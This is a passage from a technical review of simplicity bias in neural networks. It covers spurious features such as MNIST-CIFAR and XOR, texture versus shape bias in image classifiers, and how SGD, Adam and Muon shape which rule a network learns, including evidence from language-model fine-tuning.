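On the synthetic data, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all had an AUC of 0.5 when the simple feature was random and 1.0 when all the complex features were random. In the second case, even their raw scores hardly changed. A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units did the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks could learn the complex features, reaching 100% accuracy from the same number of examples once the simple feature was removed.

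The four convolutional networks that Shah and colleagues trained on MNIST-CIFAR relied entirely on the digit in each image and ignored the photograph. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the photographs. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeats the test with two models, whose accuracy was about 48% when the digits were randomised and about 99.9% when the photographs were randomised.

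Changing the activation function, optimiser or regularisation did not remove the preference. Averaging several networks did not remove it either, as one would expect if every training run produces the same error. Shah and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, but the networks still ignored every complex feature.

Networks can rely on the simple feature even when it is the worse predictor. In another experiment, the simple feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. Fully connected networks reached 94% to 95% on test data, and fell to about 50% when the simple feature was random. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have fitted many of the uninformative training examples in a way that did not generalise. A search over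 learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. The experiment covered only small networks on synthetic data, and Shah and colleagues say that the result does not rule out a fix within SGD.

Whether more data would help depends on how often the simple feature is wrong. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which favours the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting the bits to describe the rule and the bits to record the labels once the rule is known. Suppose a simple rule takes 20 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while a complex rule takes 300 bits and is always right. Recording the labels takes about 0.29 bits per example under the simple rule and none under the complex one, so the simple rule needs fewer bits in total up to about 980 examples, and the complex rule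 needs fewer beyond that. If the simple rule is never wrong, as in MNIST-CIFAR, it always needs fewer bits, however much data of the same kind engineers collect. The theory also predicts that extra data can do harm when the unreliable cue is the complex one.

This describes what an ideal compressor would choose, and gradient descent may lag behind it. In the experiment with the uninformative examples, there was enough data to learn the complex features on their own, but the networks did not switch to them.

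### How a spurious feature suppresses the true one

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows this competition step by step in a network simple enough to analyse. Each input consists of d bits with values +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂,

which is +1 when the first two bits differ and −1 when they match. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR. The third bit, x₃, equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the training examples and is its opposite in the rest. The other bits are noise. With λ = 0.01, a network that copies x₃ is right 99% of the time in training. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers of weights with the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, on new examples at every step.

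At the start of training, the outputs are close to zero and all examples influence the gradient equally. The gradient for a single bit's weight then depends on how well that bit correlates with the label. For x₃, the average of y·x₃ is 1 − 2λ, which is close to 1 when the spurious correlation is strong. For x₁, the average of y·x₁ equals the average of −x₂, which is zero, and by symmetry so is the average of y·x₂. These two bits predict the label only in combination, and a hidden unit with random weights responds only weakly to the right combination.

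Very quickly, the weight on x₃ in every hidden unit takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the spurious component grows exponentially. The XOR component also grows exponentially, but the constant push that starts its growth is smaller by a factor of about √d. After roughly log log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, the network's prediction equals x₃ on almost every input.

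The logistic loss now suppresses the true feature, which until this point has only lagged behind the spurious one. The loss weights each example by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin, the network's output multiplied by the correct label. Confidently correct examples therefore have almost no influence. Suppose that λ = 0.01 and the network relies on x₃ so strongly that the margin is 4 when x₃ agrees with the label and −4 when it does not. The 99% of examples that agree have a weight of only 0.018 each, while the remaining 1% have a weight of 0.98 each. All of the examples support the XOR component, but their average weight is 0.99 × 0.018 + 0.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.028, compared with 0.5 at the start. The output weights are larger by now, which makes up for only part of this drop. Meanwhile the spurious component continues to grow slowly, because the examples that support it still have more total weight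 than those that contradict it.

The theorem states that, with high probability, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where x₃ agrees with the label and 0% on inputs where it disagrees. This happens after roughly as many examples as SGD would need to learn XOR if x₃ were absent. The proof assumes the following, where C is a large constant:

- The fraction λ of contradicting examples is much smaller than 1/log d.
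- The learning rate lies well between log(d)/d^C and 1/log³ d.
- The number of hidden units lies well between log⁵ d and d^C.
- The scale θ of the starting weights lies well between d^(−C/2) and 1/log^(5C) d.
- Each batch contains many more than d·log⁶(d)/θ² examples.

The condition on λ is the most restrictive, since it requires the share of contradicting examples to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. Only the late, suppressive phase depends on this condition. If λ stays fixed, the spurious component stops growing once the margin reaches γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), where supporting and contradicting examples balance. LaBonte and Muthukumar show for an idealised single unit that the XOR component then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ and eventually overtakes the spurious one. If the XOR component starts at 0.01, it overtakes after about 13/η steps for λ = 0.1, 59/η for λ = 0.01 and 404/η for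 λ = 0.001. Whether a network makes the error can therefore depend on when training stops.

In simulations with 100 bits and a large enough λ, several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps. Other units continued to encode the spurious feature x₃, so the network never fully lost it. No full proof exists yet for fixed λ.

If no training example contradicts the simplest feature, a network may never learn to use the others, however long it trains. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, consider data in which one feature, the linear feature, separates the classes with a single threshold and the others need more complicated boundaries. They prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer ends up using only the linear feature, however many others there are. The proof assumes that the features are independent within each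 class, that the linear feature has a wide enough gap between the classes, and that training takes infinitely small steps and converges. Under these conditions, training ends at the rule that uses only the linear feature because that rule gives the largest margin for a given size of weights.

These proofs concern shallow networks, so they explain the behaviour of GoogLeNet only by analogy. They also do not show how much of the preference for simple rules comes from the optimiser. Shah and colleagues saw this preference in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, so it is probably not caused by any one architecture. But the function priors of these architectures may all favour simple rules, and nobody in this line of work compared the trained networks with randomly sampled ones.

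### Which layers encode the shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied three kinds of spurious feature: a small handwritten digit blended into the corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the background behind a bird (Waterbirds), and gender as a cue to hair colour in portraits (CelebA). Each data set had a clean version, in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the label, and a skewed version, in which it matched the label in more than 99% of the images. They fine-tuned four architectures pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the digit was strongly visible, fine-tuning on skewed rather than clean data raised the error on clean test images from 7.2% to 52.4% for VGG-11, an older convolutional network, and from 1.9% to 11.6% for ConvNeXt-T, a modern one.

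Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks, the last of which was the final linear layer. They then trained pairs of networks side by side. The two networks in a pair shared some of their blocks, so that part of a network could learn from clean data while the rest learned from skewed data. If E is the error on clean test images, the contributions of the first i blocks are

encoding = E(all skewed) − E(first i clean, rest skewed),

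forgetting = E(first i skewed, rest clean) − E(all clean).

Encoding measures the extent to which the early blocks make the spurious feature available to later blocks, and forgetting measures the extent to which the early blocks lose the features that predict the label on clean data.

The networks encoded the shortcut across several blocks, mostly the early and middle ones, and the location depended on the kind of feature. The transformer in the study encoded the digit mainly in its second and third blocks, while all four architectures encoded gender mainly in the fifth. The data set and the architecture together explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding happened. The optimiser and the frequency of the spurious feature had the most influence on forgetting.

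Training only the final layer on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the additional error, even though the layers below it had learned from skewed data. The network therefore still contained most of the information about the true label, but the final layer did not use it. In most cases, a final layer that learned from skewed data added almost no error when the layers below had learned from clean data, presumably because those layers no longer passed on much of the spurious feature. The networks started from ImageNet weights, which already contained useful features of objects, so retraining the final layer may recover less in a network that learns from skewed data alone.

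*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar observation for MNIST-CIFAR. It reports that networks do attend to the photograph, if the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis are taken as their most important features. This is compatible with the results of Shah and colleagues, because randomising a feature shows whether it affects the output, and a network can represent a feature internally even when that feature doesn't affect the output.

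### Texture and shape in ordinary photographs

In ordinary photographs, researchers do not control how simple or how predictive each cue is, so it is harder to establish what a network relies on. The best-known dispute is about texture, meaning repeated surface patterns such as fur or skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and four convolutional networks on 1,280 cue-conflict images. An algorithm had combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They counted how often the answer matched each cue and ignored answers that matched neither:

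shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks' scores ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet. ResNet-50, a widely used network with residual connections, scored 22.1%.

An image classifier can do fairly well on ImageNet by relying on texture. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels ranked the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the test images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The small-patch network's top-five accuracy on these images was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, with no change to its architecture.

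*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict images gave texture an unfair advantage. The texture filled the background as well as the object, and it carried over colours and fragments of outlines from its source. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have steered them towards shape.

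In their own test, they weakened one kind of cue at a time in normal photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They removed global shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and removed local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine patterns but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

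| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

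The ResNet-50 with basic training lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, came closest to people.

### Why the two tests disagree

Cue conflict measures which of two cues determines a network's prediction when they point to different classes. Suppression measures how accurately the network classifies images with one cue removed. The two tests can give different results for the same network. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each class and needs at least 2.5 units to recognise an object. In a normal photograph, local shape supplies 3 units and texture supplies 2. Without texture the network still has 3 units and succeeds, but without local shape it has only 2 and fails, so the suppression test finds reliance on shape. Now suppose a cue-conflict image spreads texture over the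 whole background and doubles its contribution to 4. The class indicated by texture gets 4 units and the class indicated by shape gets 3, so the same network appears to rely more on texture.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides direct evidence that the background matters. It reports a version of the cue-conflict test with the texture masked out around the object. With this change, the same 86 networks had substantially and consistently higher shape-bias scores.

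Another problem is that the score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. The score also depends on which answers the test allows. Across the ImageNet networks they examined, average accuracy on the cue-conflict images was 20% for shape and 30% for texture when only the test's own categories counted as answers, and 4% and 21% when all 1,000 classes did. By the formula above, these averages give shape biases of 40% and 16%. People also often could not identify the textures. Agreement between them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape. With a new set of cleaner images, Kim and colleagues raised these values to 0.80 and 0.98.

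The suppression test has its own weaknesses. Shuffling the pieces of a picture creates artificial edges between them, which may cause some of the accuracy loss attributed to missing shape. Smoothing leaves some texture, which could make texture seem less important than it is. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that modern training sometimes alters images in ways that resemble the test. Kim and colleagues add that the method does not fully account for low-level texture. The results are good evidence against a general rule that convolutional networks classify by texture, but the exact percentages depend on the filters and grid sizes used.

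### Whether the bias belongs to the architecture

The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs had the same architecture as the original network but a shape bias nearly four times as high. Convolutional networks can therefore learn a shape-based rule, and the original finding does not follow from their architecture alone, although it is often taken as a fact about them. The architecture may still favour texture when both texture and shape predict the label. The experiment does not test this, because texture no longer predicted the label after repainting.

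Comparing the two versions of ResNet-50 in the suppression test comes closer to measuring an inductive bias. Both were trained on ImageNet, where texture and shape are both informative, and the modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that remained after local shape was suppressed. The recipe included stronger regularisation, longer training and more heavily altered copies of the images, so it is unclear which change was responsible. The altered copies also change the training data. Still, architecture alone cannot explain the difference, because both networks share the same one.

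The cues a network relies on also depend on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with one standard recipe on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. Networks for everyday photographs were hurt most by the loss of local shape. Those for medical images depended more on colour, though this varied between data sets, and those for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the others did. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the intended use, and relying on texture may be appropriate for aerial and satellite images because fields and residential areas look like textures from above.

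Architecture may still play some part. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 remained about as dependent on local shape as the ResNet-50 with basic training, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that the design or limited capacity of these two networks may be the reason. The vision transformer, however, had almost the same profile as the ResNet-50 with modern training, even though it uses attention instead of convolutions. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because most of the networks were ready-made models with different training histories.

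## The same data trained with SGD, Adam and Muon

The experiments on image classifiers do not show how much of the preference for easy cues comes from the optimiser. To find out, researchers have trained the same architecture on the same data with SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser now used for some large language models. In several small tasks, the choice of optimiser determines which rule the network learns. The evidence from language models is less direct.

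### Three update rules

The rule for SGD, as given earlier, is w ← w − ηg, where g is the gradient. Engineers usually add momentum, which replaces g with an accumulation of recent gradients. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε).

Typical settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The full rule also corrects m and v for having started at zero. Dividing by √v cancels the usual size of a weight's gradient, so a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. If β₁ and β₂ are both zero, m/√v is +1 or −1, and Adam becomes sign descent, w ← w − η sign(g), which theorists often study as a simplified Adam.

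In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connect the first two rules with a single exponent, p. They divide m by v^p, so p = 0 gives SGD with momentum and p = 1/2 gives Adam. They compared networks at equal training loss to separate how far training had progressed from the path it took. This removed most of the effect of the learning rate, but not the effect of p on how updates were distributed over the weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a larger p reduced the loss on most images but could increase it on the hardest ones, and it changed which images were hardest.

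Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix W. The gradient is then a matrix G of the same shape, and the singular value decomposition splits it into separate components:

G = USVᵀ.

The columns of U and V give the direction of each component, and the diagonal matrix S holds their strengths, called singular values. Muon sets every non-zero strength to 1:

W ← W − η UVᵀ.

If G has singular values 3 and 0.1, SGD changes the weights 30 times as much along the first component as along the second, while Muon changes them equally along both. Full Muon also uses momentum and approximates the decomposition with an iterative method that takes less compute. Theoretical work mostly uses a simplified Muon that omits momentum and computes the decomposition exactly.

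### Two weights and one equation

A model with two weights can show that the choice of optimiser can change the weights that training finds. Suppose the model predicts ax₁ + bx₂, and the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and correct output 5. Every pair of weights with 2a + b = 5 fits this example perfectly.

With the loss ½(2a + b − 5)², the gradient is 2r for a and r for b, where r = 2a + b − 5, so gradient descent always moves a twice as far as b. Starting from zero, the weights follow the path (2t, t) and fit the example when 5t = 5, at (2, 1). Sign descent moves both weights equally, so they follow (t, t) and fit the example when 3t = 5, at (5/3, 5/3). The full Adam rule also reaches sign descent's solution if ε is negligible and the steps are small, because dividing by √v cancels the factor of two between the gradients.

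Both solutions have zero loss, so further training changes neither, yet they disagree on new inputs. For the input (2, −1), gradient descent predicts 3 and sign descent predicts 5/3. For (0, 3), the predictions are 3 and 5. Of all the pairs of weights that fit the example, gradient descent has found the pair with the smallest sum of squares, and sign descent has found the pair whose largest weight is smallest. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof of a similar contrast between gradient descent and Adam for linear classifiers.

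Muon would reach the same solution as gradient descent in this example. A gradient with a single row has only one singular value, so Muon changes the length of the step but not its direction. Muon can reach a different solution only when the gradient has at least two nonzero singular values.

### Learning components one at a time or all at once

The clearest theoretical difference between gradient descent and Muon appears in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by successive weight matrices without activation functions. Such a network can only compute a linear function, but its training dynamics are nonlinear. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the target function splits into components, each with a strength λ. With suitable starting weights, the network learns each component independently of the others.

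For a network of two layers, one component behaves like the product of two weights, ab, in the earlier example about starting weights, and should reach λ. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients are zero when both weights are, although the loss is not at a minimum. This is a saddle point, where the loss is flat at the point itself but falls in some directions and rises in others. Near it, gradient descent makes very slow progress. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give the known formula for the size θ of a component under gradient descent with very small steps:

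dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ).

While θ is small, it grows roughly as e^(λt), so a strong component grows exponentially faster than a weak one. Once the network has learned the strongest component, it is near another saddle point, with the remaining components still close to zero. The loss therefore falls in steps separated by plateaus.

Simplified Muon does not slow down at these points, because it rescales every component of the gradient to the same size. Both weights grow at a constant rate, so their product grows as t² until it reaches λ. The table shows two components with strengths 4 and 1, which both start at 0.001 under gradient descent and at zero under simplified Muon. The two methods have different units of time, so only the order in which they learn the components can be compared.

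| Method and time | Component with λ = 4 | Component with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, t = 2 | 1.71 | 0.007 |
| Gradient descent, t = 3 | 3.90 | 0.02 |
| Gradient descent, t = 7 | 4.00 | 0.52 |
| Simplified Muon, t = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Simplified Muon, t = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simplified Muon, t = 2 | 4 | 1 |

At t = 3, gradient descent has almost finished learning the strong component and barely begun the weak one. Muon finishes the weak component first because that component has less far to go. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, describe gradient descent's stepwise order as a simplicity bias that Muon lacks, where simplicity is measured by rank, the number of components in the function learned so far. They also prove that in a simplified attention layer without the softmax, gradient descent learns the attention heads, the layer's parallel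 units, one after another, while simplified Muon learns them all at once.

These theorems describe only the order in which components are learned. In the linear network, both methods eventually learn every component and compute the same function. The order can still affect the final rule if training stops early, or if several rules fit the data and the components learned first leave less error for the others to correct.

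### A coloured patch and a single pixel

Vasudeva and colleagues tested whether networks trained with Adam rely less on a spurious feature than networks trained with SGD. They added a small coloured patch to the top left corner of pictures of handwritten digits, red for one class (0s) and green for the other (1s and 2s). After training a two-layer network with each optimiser, they swapped the colours in the test pictures, so a network that used only the patch would get almost every picture wrong. They also trained a linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values, and measured how often each network agreed with it.

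| Optimiser | Accuracy with patch colours swapped | Agreement with the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 66.6% | 95.5% |
| Adam | 86% | 84% |

The network trained with SGD relied more on the colour and computed something closer to a linear function. A second, synthetic task suggests why. One class is a cluster of points on the left of a plane, and the other is two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient descent turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal direction and ends with a straight boundary. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, gives the smaller vertical part of the gradient the same weight as the horizontal part, so some units point diagonally and the boundary bends. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights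 and a simplified loss. Experiments with 5,000 examples and full Adam gave similar boundaries, though Adam's ordinary test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

Networks trained with Adam relied less on spurious features than those trained with SGD, but still relied on them. Vasudeva and colleagues repeated the MNIST-CIFAR test, in which each image shows a digit above a photograph. In the training images, the photograph always matched the label and the digit matched it 95% of the time. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of digit and photograph was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. When they retrained only the last layer on balanced data, it rose to 71.0% and 84.7%, so the networks trained with Adam had also encoded more information about the photographs. Adam also had higher accuracy on the worst group in four other data sets, two of images and two of text.

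Dragutinović and colleagues obtained the opposite result with a different spurious feature. Each of the ten handwritten digits came with one lit pixel whose position depended on the digit, so both the digit's shape and the pixel's position predicted the label. They trained a small convolutional network and tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with another class's pixel.

At the default pixel brightness, the network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. When digit and pixel disagreed at the end of training, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the Muon network, which followed the pixel more often. SGD also did better than Adam. Training for 100 passes through the data instead of 10 did not reverse the result for SGD. But Muon did better than SGD when the pixel was brighter, or when only 90% or 95% of the training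 images contained it.

The two-weight example helps explain how both results can hold. Suppose both inputs indicate the label, the first with size 2 and the second with size 1. Under gradient descent, the first input contributes 4 of the output of 5 and the second contributes 1. Under sign descent, they contribute 10/3 and 5/3, so the weaker input has more influence than under gradient descent. If the weaker input is spurious and changes sign, the output falls from 5 to 3 under gradient descent and to 5/3 under sign descent, so gradient descent has the smaller error. If the stronger input is spurious and changes sign, the outputs are −3 and −5/3, so gradient descent has the larger error.

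SGD therefore helps when the intended feature is stronger than the spurious one, and does harm when the spurious feature is stronger. The coloured patch was probably the stronger cue in the experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, and the faint pixel was the weaker cue in the other experiment. The stronger feature is not always the simpler one. SGD favoured the shape of the digit even though the position of one lit pixel is a simpler cue by most measures, including the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary.

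To compare the optimisers across brightness levels, Dragutinović and colleagues used the highest accuracy each network reached at any time in training on digits without the pixel. This measure helps an optimiser that learns one feature long before the other, because accuracy can peak between the two. Engineers could stop training at that peak only if they had test pictures without the spurious feature. The results at the end of training do not have this problem, and at the default brightness they also favoured SGD.

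### Tasks with a shared structure

Learning everything at once could also prevent a network from finding one rule that covers many cases. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a routing task, a toy version of a model that handles several kinds of input and output, with seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own vectors, and the network has to turn each number into a fixed output vector that is the same for every destination. Each source has its own input layer and each destination has its own output layer, but all share a hidden layer of 64 × 64 weights. The network has no activation functions.

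Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairs of source and destination. Source 1 appears with destinations 1 and 2, source 2 with destinations 2 and 3, and so on, up to source 7 with destinations 7 and 1. A network can fit these pairs either by translating every source into a common code that all destinations read, which also works for the other 35 pairs, or by storing a separate solution for each training pair.

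SGD and simplified Muon both reduced the training loss to almost zero, but only the SGD network gave correct outputs for the unseen pairs. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, which matches the four numbers, while the Muon network's hidden layer had a considerably higher rank. A possible explanation comes from an earlier analysis of gradient descent in this task, which found that a component that serves many pairs grows exponentially faster than one that serves a single pair, because it receives a gradient from all of them. Muon removes this advantage by making all components of the update equally strong, so the outcome depends on other conditions, such as the starting weights.

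This is a clearer case of inductive bias than the pixel experiment. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, the architecture can express both, and only the optimiser differs.

The cycle task applies the same idea to a small transformer. The numbers 1 to 8 form a circle, and each sequence moves around it with a constant skip. With skip 3, a sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 and repeats. The model learns to predict the next number from sequences with skips 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test uses skip −2, as in 7, 5, 3, 1. The general rule is to repeat the difference between the last two numbers. A model could also fit the training data by storing which number follows each pair of successive numbers, but it would then have nothing stored for pairs with skip −2.

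The transformer trained with SGD predicted skip −2 nearly as well as skip 2, while the one trained with Muon did well on all the training skips but badly on −2. The SGD network relied mainly on one of its two attention heads, and the Muon network used both more evenly. Dragutinović and colleagues take this as a sign that Muon learned related skips separately. They found the same difference with three or four heads in each layer, and when they left out −1 instead of −2.

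However, SGD succeeded only in a very reduced transformer, which had two layers of attention without the small networks that normally follow them, no layer normalisation, and a squared-error loss. SGD failed on skip −2 when the researchers switched to cross-entropy, added layer normalisation, or added the small networks, and language models normally have all three. It also did poorly with smaller attention heads. Adam and its variant AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, failed even in the reduced transformer.

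The head-based explanation is also incomplete, since Muon failed even with a single head per layer. Neither weight decay nor introducing the skips gradually helped Muon. Unlocking the weights one head at a time did improve AdamW's performance on skip −2. This supports the idea that the order in which weights develop matters, although the result varied widely with the learning rate.

### Evidence from language models

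Nobody has repeated these comparisons in a large language model. Dragutinović and colleagues note that researchers do not yet know how to train models that large with SGD, because training becomes unstable. The practical choice is between Adam and Muon, and the theory suggests neither follows the stepwise path of gradient descent. In a simplified linear network, sign descent and simplified Muon behave identically.

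Noise may restore some of the order, because the gradient of a small batch differs randomly from the full gradient. If the noise is large, the sign of a small gradient is positive in some batches and negative in others, and the average step becomes small. Jacobs and Burkholz calculate the average sign of a gradient a under normally distributed noise with standard deviation s as

erf(a / (√2 s)),

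where erf is the error function, which is almost a straight line near zero. With s = 10, the average is about 0.08 for a = 1 and 0.31 for a = 4. The larger gradient now produces a step almost four times as large, whereas without noise both steps have size 1. In deep linear networks, Muon with small batches therefore learns strong components before weak ones, though in their theory the delays are shorter than under gradient descent. They also found that smaller batches led to internal representations with fewer important components in vision transformers and language models.

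The batch noise in language-model training might therefore give Muon a simplicity bias that the full-batch theory misses. But in the routing task, simplified Muon still failed on the unseen pairs despite the noise from using only 14 examples per update. Jacobs and Burkholz's theory also assumes that noise is equally strong in all directions, which they acknowledge is not true of real batches.

Other studies compare language models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set for a particular task. Fine-tuning can make a model forget, which researchers measure as the increase in its loss on text like that used in pretraining, the first stage of training. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2-small, an early language model, with AdamW and with Muon. Muon reached a slightly lower loss on held-out text (2.974 against 3.010) and spread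 the weights over more components. The layers' average stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, was 115 with Muon and 66 with AdamW. This agrees with the results from small networks, in which Muon strengthens weak components along with strong ones.

They then fine-tuned both models on mathematics, instructions and code. For the same improvement on the new task, each model forgot least when they used the optimiser from its pretraining. Models fine-tuned with SGD could learn the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more. When they used one optimiser throughout, Muon lost its advantage on mathematics. Liu and colleagues suggest, from a further experiment with synthetic text, that Muon tends strongly towards rote memorisation, which makes it harder to learn a pattern from the few examples in fine-tuning. This resembles what happened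 in the routing and cycle tasks, but the evidence for the explanation comes from a small model and artificial data.

Which optimiser gives better results after fine-tuning can also depend on the amount of pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs with models of 30 to 600 million weights. The study varied the learning rates widely and compared the best combinations of learning and forgetting that each pretrained model could reach. Muon always had the lower pretraining loss. With little pretraining data it was also better after fine-tuning, but with more data AdamW overtook it. On a set of mathematical questions, this happened at 320 pretraining tokens per weight in the smallest models and at only 10 in the largest. If the trend continues, AdamW would have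 the advantage in most larger models, but the largest model in the study was very small compared with current ones.

To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues look at how easily a small disturbance can change a model's answer. Before it computes probabilities, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score. Their margin-to-spread ratio is

(score of the correct token − average score of the wrong tokens) / standard deviation of the wrong scores.

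If the correct token scores 10 and the wrong ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is (10 − 4) / 2 = 3. If the standard deviation were 4, the ratio would be only 1.5, and some wrong tokens would probably score close to the correct one. In the language models, Muon had the higher ratio with little data, and AdamW had the higher ratio with a lot. For a single matrix that stores random associations, there is a proof that gradient descent's ratio improves relative to Muon's as the number of associations grows. The proof covers only one step from zero and uses gradient descent instead of AdamW, so the measurements on the language models are stronger evidence.

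The two studies disagree about models pretrained with Muon. Li and colleagues confirm that models pretrained with AdamW do better when fine-tuned with AdamW, but find no optimiser that is consistently best for fine-tuning models pretrained with Muon. Both studies measure loss on held-out text, which shows how well a model learns and retains material but not which of several possible rules it has adopted. They are therefore only indirect evidence that Muon makes language models miss shared structure.

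At least one result contradicts any general claim that Muon produces less structured solutions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce a single image, such as a skull or a butterfly, from pixel coordinates. They removed redundant units and then slightly altered each remaining weight. They scored how well the network had divided the image into meaningful parts by the share of these changes after which a vision-language model still recognised the object. Muon reached a lower training loss than Adam, and lower loss went together with higher scores. However, a network that redraws one image is very different from a language model, and the score depends on another model's judgement.

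### Choosing an optimiser for the solution it finds

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should design and choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce, not only for speed. They trace the emphasis on speed to convex optimisation, the study of losses without separate valleys, where the choice of optimiser usually affects only how quickly training reaches the minimum. Strictly, this is true only if the minimum is unique. The loss in the two-weight example is convex, but its minima form a line, and the optimiser still decides which one training reaches.

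Because the optimiser limits which expressible functions training can reach, changing it could also make the same architecture more or less capable. Pascanu and colleagues propose using this effect deliberately, even if this slows training. One existing example is SAM, an optimiser designed to find weights that generalise better rather than to converge faster. It favours weights where small changes raise the loss only a little.

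In another demonstration by Pascanu and colleagues, a small network learned three versions of the MNIST digits in succession, each with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. Networks trained with Shampoo had a lower average error on all three versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW. The researchers used the same starting weights for all three optimisers and tuned each one's settings separately. Shampoo also produced representations with fewer important dimensions. The researchers suggest that this leaves more room for later tasks, so that new learning interferes less with old.

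They consider two objections. The first is that rewriting the network's weights, as in the earlier example with φ³, could achieve the same bias without changing the optimiser. They accept this, but reply that some biases may be easier to build into the optimiser, and that engineers who adapt a large pretrained model often cannot change its architecture. The second is that researchers should let a system learn what it needs from data instead of designing preferences by hand. They answer that every optimiser already has some preference, so it is better to understand and use it.

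The language-model studies complicate the first reply. Liu and colleagues found that changing the optimiser at fine-tuning increases forgetting, so engineers may have to choose one before pretraining, when the choice is most expensive to test. They would also need to know something about the features in their data. In the pixel experiment, SGD was the better choice for a faint pixel but the worse one for a bright pixel, and training accuracy did not show which case applied.

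## Brackets and questions: which rule independent runs learn

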